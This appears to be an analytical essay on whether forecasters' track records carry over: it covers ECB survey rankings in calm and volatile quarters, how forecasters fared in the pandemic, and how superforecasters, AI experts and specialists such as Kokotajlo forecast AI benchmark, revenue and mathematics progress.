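The European Central Bank has run its Survey of Professional Forecasters since January 1999. Each quarter, about 55 forecasters from banks and other institutions predict economic growth, inflation and unemployment. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2024; published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2026) followed those who had answered a given question at least 50 times, between 21 and 34 forecasters per question. Its outcome data end in the third quarter of 2019, so the study covers the global financial crisis and the euro-area debt crisis but not the pandemic.

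Some quarters are much harder to forecast than others, and forecasters miss different quarters. Rich and Tracy therefore related each person's errors to the group's:

forecaster's error = intercept + slope × group's average error + noise

An error is the distance between forecast and outcome in percentage points, and the group's average error measures how hard the quarter was. Someone who performs just like the group has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The slope is how quickly a person's errors grow as forecasting gets harder. The intercept is a fixed amount added to the error in every quarter, so it matters most when errors are small. Here are two invented forecasters:

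| Group's average error | Intercept −0.2, slope 1.4 | Intercept 0.2, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

They trade places in the ranking as conditions worsen, as forecasters A and B did in the earlier example. A forecaster with a negative intercept and a slope below 1 would beat the group in all conditions, and one with a positive intercept and a slope above 1 would always do worse than the group. If most forecasters were one of these two types, the ranking would be stable.

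Most forecasters either beat the group in calm quarters and fell behind in volatile ones, or did the reverse, and the two types were about equally common. In an earlier version of the study, Rich and Tracy (2021) plotted one unemployment forecaster of each type. The one who did better in calm quarters was ahead only when the group's average error was below 0.435 points, which was the case in about 40% of quarters. For a similar pair forecasting growth in the 2024 version, the order switched at the 59th percentile of the group's average error. These pairs are only illustrations, but in both cases the order changed well within the range of ordinary quarters.

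Rich and Tracy also used the fitted lines to rank all 33 forecasters of growth one year ahead at several levels of difficulty. Five of them, identified by the survey's code numbers, show how much the ranks could move:

| Forecaster | Rank when average error is 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| 22 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 94 | 29 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| 52 | 30 | 28 | 8 | 4 |
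| 36 | 32 | 33 | 33 | 30 |

Across all 33 forecasters, rankings from calm quarters were still a fair guide to a bad quarter but a poor one to an extreme quarter. An average error of 0.5 marks a fairly calm quarter, and about nine in ten quarters had an average error below 1.5. The forecasters' ranks at those two levels have a correlation of 0.65. The correlation drops to 0.28 between 0.5 and 6, the worst level of the financial crisis, and to −0.17 between the calmest level (0.25) and the worst.

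Past performance was also better at identifying weak forecasters than strong ones. Of the ten worst forecasters when the average error was 0.5, eight were still among the ten worst when it was 1.5, but only four of the ten best kept their place in the top ten. Past scores for COVID-19 death models likewise helped to screen out bad models but not to identify which would be best next.

There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. The largest average errors for growth all come from around the financial crisis, so the crisis ranks depend heavily on a few forecasts per person. Chance can also produce the same pattern as real differences. Each person's fitted line has to pass through their average, so if luck makes the slope too steep, it also makes the intercept too low, and the person is grouped with those who do better in calm conditions. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though.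 For every question except point forecasts of inflation a year ahead, Rich and Tracy could reject the hypothesis that all forecasters had the same slope.

Other evidence suggests that the camps are partly real. Rich and Tracy repeated the analysis on the probabilities that forecasters gave for ranges of outcomes. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, 19 of 23 forecasters mostly stayed in the same one of the four types across growth, inflation and unemployment and both forecast horizons. With single-number forecasts, only about a third did. Forecasters who gave good probabilities for unemployment in volatile quarters therefore often did so for growth and inflation too.

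Using this in practice would require knowing how volatile the next year will be. Rich and Tracy tested how much perfect knowledge would help by giving more weight to forecasters whose fitted lines put them ahead of the group at the difficulty that actually occurred. In eight surveys, the weighted average of individual errors was 13% to 36% lower than the plain average. But the weights relied on the whole 20-year record and each survey's actual difficulty, which nobody knew when making the forecasts. This missing information may also explain why economists have found it so hard to beat a simple average of forecasts.

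### Are some forecasters better at all?

Economists argued about whether forecasters differ in ability before they asked whether rankings last. Rich and Tracy trace the dispute to 1987, when Herman Stekler ranked 24 forecasters of the American economy and found significant differences in ability. Three years later, Roy Batchelor replied that Stekler had used the wrong test statistic and that the right one gave no evidence of differences.

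Antonello D'Agostino, Kieran McQuinn and Karl Whelan used a much larger sample in 2012, covering 309 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2009. They divided each person's squared error by the group's average squared error for the same quarter, then averaged these ratios over time. To estimate how much scores would differ by luck alone, they shuffled the forecasts at random among the participants in each survey and recalculated the scores. They repeated this 1,000 times. The best real forecasters were not clearly better than the luckiest shuffled ones. Only a small group stood out, and its forecasts were much worse than luck would explain. Aidan Meyler applied the same method to the European survey in 2020 and found little evidence that anyone was significantly better or worse than the rest.

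Rich and Tracy think these tests were likely to miss real differences. One-year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters overlap, so their errors are related. Meyler dealt with this by using only every fourth survey at a time, which left at most 20 forecasts per person in each test. Dividing by the group's average error also gives people little credit for doing well in a crisis. Someone who misses by 0.5 points when the group misses by 2 gets a ratio of 0.25, which is 0.75 better than the average of 1. Someone who misses by 2 when the group misses by 0.5 gets a ratio of 4, which is 3 worse.

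The more basic problem is that two forecasters can have equal averages without being equally good in either easy or hard quarters. Suppose half of all quarters have an average error of 0.25 and half have 0.75. The two invented forecasters in the table above would both average 0.5, one by being very good in easy quarters and the other by being fairly good in hard ones. They would tie on a test of averages, but anyone who knew a recession had started should prefer the second.

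In 2023, Ulrich Hounyo and Kajal Lahiri reached the opposite conclusion from D'Agostino and colleagues. They argued that shuffling each forecast separately ignores the shocks that hit all forecasters at once. Their version of the test keeps those shared shocks, and on the American survey it strongly rejected equal ability, among middling forecasters as well as the best.

Rich and Tracy reran this test on the European data and got the same answer, but the result is hard to interpret. For growth a year ahead, the best forecaster scored 0.67, where lower is better and the group's average is about 1. In simulations of chance, the best forecaster scored between 1.11 and 1.70. The worst forecaster scored 1.55, compared with 2.71 to 4.21 in the simulations. Even the worst forecaster therefore did better than chance, but the score compares people with their own group, and a whole group can't outperform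 itself. The test may be detecting something other than differences between people. Rich and Tracy's own regressions are better evidence that those differences exist. Hounyo and Lahiri also ranked people by their average over the whole period, so their rankings don't show whether the order stayed the same.

### A few quarters can decide a comparison

Siliverstovs compared two ways of estimating euro-area growth just after a quarter had ended in *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements* (2021). One was a statistical model that used five monthly indicators, such as industrial production and exports. The other simply gave the average of past growth rates. These are the average squared errors:

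| Quarters | Past average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Expansions, 2006–2019 | 0.066 | 0.088 |
| Recessions, 2006–2019 | 2.146 | 0.577 |
| Recessions, including early 2020 | 24.482 | 9.030 |

Over 2006–2019, the model's squared error was 61% lower overall but 33% higher in expansions, which, judging from the figures, made up about four-fifths of the quarters. Its excellent overall record came from the few recession quarters, so someone who chose it for that record would usually have got the worse forecast. Siliverstovs recommends reporting expansions and recessions separately, because the three pandemic quarters made this imbalance far worse.

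Extreme quarters can also hide a real forecasting advantage. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) evaluates American forecasters' estimates of current-quarter growth against a rule that repeats the last published figure. Standard tests favour the forecasters only if the COVID-19 quarters are left out.

This can happen even if the forecasters did far better than the rule during the pandemic. The usual test divides the average advantage by its standard error and looks for a result of about 2 or more. Suppose the forecasters' squared error is lower by 0.3 on average over 50 quarters, with a standard deviation of 1. The test gives 0.3 × √50 = 2.1, which counts as significant. If the forecasters then win one more quarter by 100, their average advantage rises to 2.3, but the standard deviation jumps to 14 and the test result falls to about 1.2.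 The larger that single win, the closer the result gets to 1.

But judging forecasters separately on volatile periods rewards those who always predict disaster. For this reason, *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) treats its pandemic results as only illustrative. Its proposed method, which builds ranges from the International Monetary Fund's forecasts, generally beat the alternatives in 2013–2019. In 2020–2023 the ranking was mixed, and every method's ranges contained too few outcomes on average.

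Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, observes that a forecast can be accurate on average and still be unreliable. He evaluates forecasts the way investors evaluate funds, by risk as well as average performance. By that standard, forecaster A from the earlier example may be a bad choice for a central bank, despite being more accurate on average.

### Did experience of earlier crises help?

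If forecasters differ in how well they cope with a crisis, having been through a similar one might be part of the reason. Agarwal and Chalwati (2023), in *Analyst forecast accuracy during COVID-19*, tested this on the stock analysts who forecast companies' quarterly earnings. They called analysts experienced if they followed companies whose managers had talked most about SARS, swine flu, Ebola or Zika in earnings calls between 2014 and 2018. The errors below are percentages of the share price, for each analyst's last forecast before the results came out:

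| Analysts | 2019 | From January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Without epidemic experience | 0.389 | 0.615 |
| With epidemic experience | 0.541 | 0.631 |

The experienced analysts' errors rose by only 0.090, while the others' rose by 0.226. Agarwal and Chalwati conclude that experience made analysts more accurate in the pandemic. But the experienced group had much larger errors beforehand, and in these averages it only caught up with the others. When the researchers counted all forecasts, including earlier ones that the analysts later revised, the experienced group was slightly more accurate during the pandemic, with an average error of 0.649 against 0.675.

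The result changed little after controlling for features of the company and the analyst. The experienced analysts' advantage was also larger where it should have mattered most, such as in states with long lockdowns and for companies that few analysts followed. Still, the comparison assumes that both groups' errors would have risen equally without the difference in experience. That may not hold, because the experienced analysts covered companies that were unusually exposed to disease, and the pandemic may have affected those companies' earnings differently. The study also does not show whether the analysts with the best earlier records stayed ahead.

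Personal memory may have helped some people anticipate the inflation that followed the pandemic. Stevanovic (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, reports that people over 60, who had lived through the inflation of the 1970s, said in a household survey from early 2021 that they expected higher inflation. Younger people kept expecting prices to behave as they had in recent years. The older group was right this time, but people who remember the 1970s might also expect high inflation after shocks that don't cause it.

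### What forecasters changed after March 2020

Economic modellers could not wait to find out who was good in a pandemic. Ho (2021), in *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent*, reviews how they adapted. American output fell by 9% in the second quarter of 2020, and the largest quarterly fall in the recession of 2007–09 had been 2%. Many of the models Ho discusses are versions of one equation:

this period's economy = B × last period's economy + C × new shocks

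B sets how long the effects of a shock last, and C sets how large shocks usually are. Suppose unemployment suddenly rises by 10 percentage points. After six months, 5.3 points of the rise remain if B is 0.9 a month, but only 0.5 points remain if B is 0.6. The forecast for the autumn of 2020 therefore depended almost entirely on B, which modellers had estimated from earlier recessions.

Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri found that when they added the pandemic months to their data without adjustment, their model produced absurd forecasts, including recessions that kept deepening without end. They instead treated the spring of 2020 as a time of unusually large shocks and gave those months less weight in the estimates. A month with shocks ten times the normal size counts a hundredth as much as a normal month. They also assumed that the size of shocks would return to normal gradually, which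 made their forecast ranges much wider. Several outcomes in the following months fell outside or on the edge of the old, narrower 95% band.

That fixed the ranges but left B almost unchanged, so the model still implied that high unemployment would last a long time. But unemployment fell quickly because many layoffs were temporary. Primiceri and Andrea Tambalotti added a separate COVID-19 shock to the model and assumed its effects would spread through the economy like those of earlier shocks. In April 2020, even their 95% ranges missed the quick rebound in unemployment and consumption.

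Other modellers looked for more information. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song updated their quarterly forecasts with monthly data as it came out, while keeping the relationships estimated up to January 2020. Claudia Foroni, Massimiliano Marcellino and Dalibor Stevanovic adjusted their models using the errors the same models had made in the 2007–09 recession. Ho's shorter article, *How Macroeconomic Forecasters Adjusted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), compares several of their forecasts with the results:

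| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Schorfheide and Song, 30 June: output in the second quarter, against late 2019 | −12% | −10% |
| Schorfheide and Song, 30 June: investment, against late 2019 | −22% | −9% |
| Foroni and colleagues, April data: output in the second quarter, annual rate | −10% | −33% |
| Foroni and colleagues, April data: investment, annual rate | −25% | −27% |

Schorfheide and Song's good forecast for output came after the quarter had ended. The model had predicted a fall of only 4% on 30 April and 15% on 31 May. Its investment forecast failed because investment usually falls much more than output in a recession, but this time it did not. Ho argues that the modellers could have anticipated this from economic theory, as companies have less reason to cancel long-term projects if they expect a short slump. Foroni and colleagues expected output to keep falling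 in the third quarter, at an annual rate of about 5%, because it had done so in the earlier recession, but it grew at an annual rate of 38%.

The assumptions that failed were mostly about how long the damage would last and which parts of the economy would fall together. Ho thinks some of these failures were foreseeable, because economists were already discussing a short recession in March 2020. But he was writing in 2021, when the rebound was known, and a modeller who had assumed a quick recovery in 2008 would have been badly wrong. His practical advice does not depend on guessing correctly. He recommends that modellers treat B as "probably close" to its old value, not identical to it, so that the forecast ranges include a fast recovery and new data can move the estimate. He also recommends that they state their assumptions plainly, so that a reader who expects a shorter recession knows which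 way to adjust the forecast.

Using data up to December 2020, Serena Ng found that less had changed than the failures suggest. Once she added COVID-19 cases and hospital admissions to her model, economic indicators moved together much as before. The remaining volatility was about as high as in the recessions of the 1970s, the early 1980s and 2007–09. Another group of researchers, who did not use health data, had estimated a volatility peak about three times that of 2007–09. But Ng first removed the initial collapse of March 2020 and the change in each indicator's average after it. Forecasters also could not have used her approach that spring, because nobody could yet estimate how infections affected the economy.

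People could take the virus into account without first estimating that relationship. *LGB+* (2026) compares traditional economic models, machine-learning models and the US Survey of Professional Forecasters before and after the pandemic. Most models that had done well before it struggled afterwards, and many that had done poorly improved. The survey performed well in both periods for everything except inflation, and the paper credits the forecasters' judgement and up-to-date information. This is some evidence that professional forecasters as a group kept their record through the shock better than individual models did. But the comparison uses the survey's combined forecast, so it does not show whether the most accurate individuals before 2020 were still the most accurate afterwards.

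## Do good track records carry over to questions about AI progress?

The pandemic hit the economy within a few weeks, but AI has been improving quickly for several years, so forecasters have had time to see their mistakes and correct them. Superforecasters took part in several of the contests with questions about AI, and their results show how well a track record on elections and wars carries over.

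### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then joined mixed groups and forecast again. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

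By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Three of the AI questions asked about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

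| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84. But the experts gave the four outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. The questions were far from independent, though, because all four answers depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as only one independent question, the factor is about 2.8, which a good earlier record could easily outweigh.

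Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts had nearly identical scores, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

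Climate technology, unlike AI, improved more slowly than the participants expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

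On both climate technology and AI, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. New technologies often arrive late, so forecasters who assume delay will usually do well. But they will do badly on the few technologies that arrive early, and you can't tell this from their track records on other questions.

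### Did superforecasters learn from the early surprises?

The same weakness had already appeared in a series of contests organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, summarises their results from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the actual score fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. The superforecasters, who took part through the prediction market Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

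By the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This miss is stronger evidence against the superforecasters than the first, because by then everyone had seen how quickly scores could rise. However, the contests covered only a few benchmarks, and one of them, MATH, was also in the 2022 tournament, so the two sets of results partly reflect the same unexpected rise in scores.

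### The expert panel and the forecasts for 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first surveys, the superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, checks a number of forecasts against 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead arrived in six to 18 months.

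The table below uses three measures. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon, from the research group METR, is the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long a human expert would take.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
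|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, most others lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours for most, Todd 6 hours | Over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% for most | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

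Both benchmark scores passed the forecasts for the end of 2026 before that year began. Only 23% of the panel's experts expected FrontierMath to be close to its ceiling by the end of 2030.

Todd chose which forecasts to check, and many of them were his own, so this is not a full scoring of the panel. His forecasts for the two benchmarks were both too low, but his forecast of $225 billion in AI company revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

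The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to the time horizon question, which was part of its April and May 2026 survey. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

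Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that METR's similar measure for a 50% success rate doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. At that speed, 1.5 hours in April would become about 8 hours by the end of December. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implies a doubling time of just over four months. Most panellists therefore expected the latest trend to slow to about half its speed.

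The superforecasters adjusted over time. When the panel repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, their average answer had risen by about twice as much as the experts'. Superforecasters used to expect slower progress than experts, but the median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

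### Mathematics

The largest errors concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

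A median of 2054 means a 50% chance by that year. If the chance were the same every year, that would be about 2.3% a year, or about 4% by September 2026. Forecasts made much nearer the time were hardly higher. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

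The panel's experts expected faster progress than the conference researchers did, but they still underestimated it. In 2025 their median was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". As with the economists who correctly predicted an extreme event, one correct bold forecast is weak evidence that Schmidt will be right next time.

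### Forecasts that were about right

A survey for 2025 shows that people can forecast AI benchmarks well. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They predicted the best score on five benchmarks at the end of the year:

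| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were very close on two benchmarks and far off only on Cybench. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, their errors total 40 points, compared with 121 for a forecast of no change. That gives a skill of about 0.67, far better than individuals achieved in the 2022 tournament, though a no-change forecast is easy to beat when scores are rising fast.

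The respondents were also much better calibrated on benchmarks than the British experts were on the pandemic. Between 70% and 87% of their usable 80% ranges contained the actual score, depending on the benchmark, though fewer than two in five respondents gave such ranges.

Some respondents had an advantage because they answered after the biggest surprise of the year. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before that result was about 30% below the eventual score, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

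Even so, the survey's median forecast was 40% by the end of 2025, while most members of the expert panel, answering months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Part of the gap may come from different starting points, since the survey used OpenAI's own figure for o3 and Epoch AI measured the same model at about 19%. But anyone could join the survey, while the panel included 60 people chosen for their accuracy. Knowing the field, or simply expecting fast progress, seems to have helped more than a general forecasting record.

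Epoch AI's comparison of respondents by their long-term views suggests that knowledge of the field matters more to accuracy than those views do. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Those who expected such machines later did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

The same respondents greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and expected it to triple, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome.

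Forecasts of public concern were too high. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Todd and most forecasters in the panel correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. A rule that always predicts no change would also have been right, so this is weak evidence of their skill. But it does show that people don't always underestimate AI. The forecasts were too low for what AI could do and what its makers earned, and about right or too high for some of its effects on everyone else.

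### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere fail. He says leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would advance every year. The AI systems did so even though the best of them did not differ significantly from professional human forecasters on a general set of questions (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

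One possible cause is a lack of base rates. In 2022, few generations of language models had taken the same tests, and the most obvious comparison, with new technologies in general, suggested slow progress. But forecasters often had a usable trend and ignored it. Epoch AI found that some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts in the 2025 survey argued that the test was hard but did not extrapolate from existing scores. In the 2022 tournament, simple trend extrapolation did at least as well as the median of all participants.

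Todd blames much of his own error on a change of trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. For example, if a capability's doubling time falls from seven months to 3.5, it doubles four times in 14 months instead of twice. A forecaster who expects three doublings predicts an eightfold increase, but the actual increase is sixteenfold.

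Splitting the difference was reasonable at first, but not once more data arrived. Todd corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts were better afterwards, but the panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was still based on a much slower pace. The change in 2024 also can't explain why the superforecasters' forecasts were too low in Steinhardt's contests, because those ended in 2023.

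Todd's other explanation is that he read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. If the number of problems an AI can solve keeps doubling at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles four times reaches 32%. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points each time expects 10%. This explains why forecasts for new, hard benchmarks were so often too low. Near the top of a test, forecasts err in the other direction, because a score above 50% can't double. The forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, which started at 72%, were too high.

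Alexander reports that some experts see no anomaly, and they have a good argument, because the outcomes of AI questions are correlated. A surprising jump in the ability of language models raises their scores in mathematics, programming and reading together, and raises revenue too. Twenty missed forecasts may therefore reflect only one or two independent mistakes, which good forecasters also make.

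That argument is strong for any single round of forecasts but weaker for several rounds in a row. Before each new round, forecasters knew about the last surprise and could start from the new scores, so a well-calibrated group should have been too high about as often as too low. The superforecasters were too low in both years of Steinhardt's contests, on AI in the 2022 tournament, on AI company revenue for 2026 and, if the September result holds, on the Millennium problem in the summer of 2026. These rounds overlap somewhat, and people are more likely to write about dramatic misses than about forecasts that were slightly too high. The evidence still favours a real tendency to forecast too low, and the 2025 survey suggests that this comes from how particular groups forecast rather than from AI progress being impossible to predict.

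People who work on AI full time have sometimes underestimated its progress too. The Redwood Research post describes two models released in late 2025 as significantly above its writer's expectations. The writer raised those expectations, and the next models still exceeded them.

### Do records earned on AI predict better?

If general records transfer poorly, a record on AI itself might be a better guide. The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo's. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that describes each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) goes through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

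Kokotajlo expected text-predicting models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work as agents that call on one another. All of this happened roughly when he expected. He also foresaw that revenue in 2023 would cover training costs of over $100 million, and that AI assistants would become useful in 2026. His estimate of hundreds of millions of chatbot users was too low. He expected no effect on economic growth by 2026.

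He was wrong about much of the politics and some of the industry. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for different ideological groups. He also expected chip factories to open faster than they did, and thought agents would emerge from training language models to play games.

This is one essay, and much of it is too loosely worded to score. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we hear most about the one who turned out to be right. Kokotajlo thinks he was partly lucky with the exact years, and he told Collier that the record should change a reader's mind by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

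Kokotajlo's next forecast is a fairer test, because he made it after people had begun to notice his first. *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with several co-authors in April 2025, contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%. At that pace, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes 16 months.

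The scenario predicted a best SWE-Bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. It forecast that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $18 billion at the end of the year, and it was $20 billion. It also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own work, but Todd, who is not one of the scenario's authors, also ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. It predicted faster progress in capabilities than occurred, while the superforecasters predicted slower progress. Part of the scenario's error was expected, because it describes the path its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

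Other AI specialists had less consistent results. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey. Reviewing her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that they had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She published new forecasts in January 2026, and by the following month those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters, came 14th in the same survey. That suggests a general record can carry over to AI for some people, but Epoch AI picked out both names after seeing the results, and it doesn't report how other forecasters with strong records did. The organisers have repeated the survey for 2026, so anyone who takes part in both years will have two sets of scores on similar questions.

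A record on AI may also cover only part of what matters. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best AI records earned them on technical questions, often by extending trends that others thought absurd. Nardo's list of correct predictions from *What 2026 Looks Like* is mostly technical, while the list of wrong ones is mostly political and cultural. *AI 2027* has a similar pattern. It predicted that China would bring its leading AI companies together under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other.

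Nardo's evidence comes mainly from one forecaster, and Kokotajlo disputes part of the pattern. He thinks AI's effect on public debate could be large and hidden, and that he was, if anything, too cautious about how widely people would use AI. But COVID-19 models showed a similar pattern. The model that was consistently good at forecasting deaths was erratic on cases in the same months. Forecasters have no steady trend to extend when predicting whether governments will restrict AI or how voters will react to job losses. On such questions, someone with an excellent record on benchmark scores may have no advantage over a superforecaster, whose record comes from political questions.

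## What does this record imply for forecasts of transformative AI?

Forecasts of transformative AI combine technical questions, on which some AI specialists have done well, with political ones, on which they have not. They also usually extend decades ahead, while nearly all the scored forecasts of AI and the pandemic extended a few years at most. The pandemic is the best-documented case of forecasters facing something new, so it matters how closely transformative AI resembles it.

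### How far the pandemic comparison holds

Infections and AI capabilities can both grow exponentially, so a modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the outcome. In late February 2020, someone who expected cases outside China to double every eight days, when they were actually doubling every four, would have expected three doublings by 20 March instead of six, making their forecast too low by a factor of eight. If someone expects the length of the tasks AI can do to double every seven months and it actually doubles every 3.5, their forecast will be too low by the same factor after 21 months.

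Forecasters were also misled by past cases in both situations. For COVID-19, they relied on how long earlier vaccines had taken, and for AI, on how slowly new technologies usually arrive. In each situation, the answers to many questions also depend on one underlying cause.

People also react to forecasts, which is why nobody can score the Imperial College projection of British deaths. A government that believes a forecast of an AI catastrophe may prevent the catastrophe, and a forecast of fast progress may attract investment that speeds progress up.

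Pandemics have precedents, and modellers got new data every week. The American experts who badly underestimated cases in mid-March 2020 came much closer a week later. But someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 may wait 14 years to find out whether that was sensible. Good forecasters in the pandemic were better at adjusting to changes than at anticipating them, and they can't adjust without feedback.

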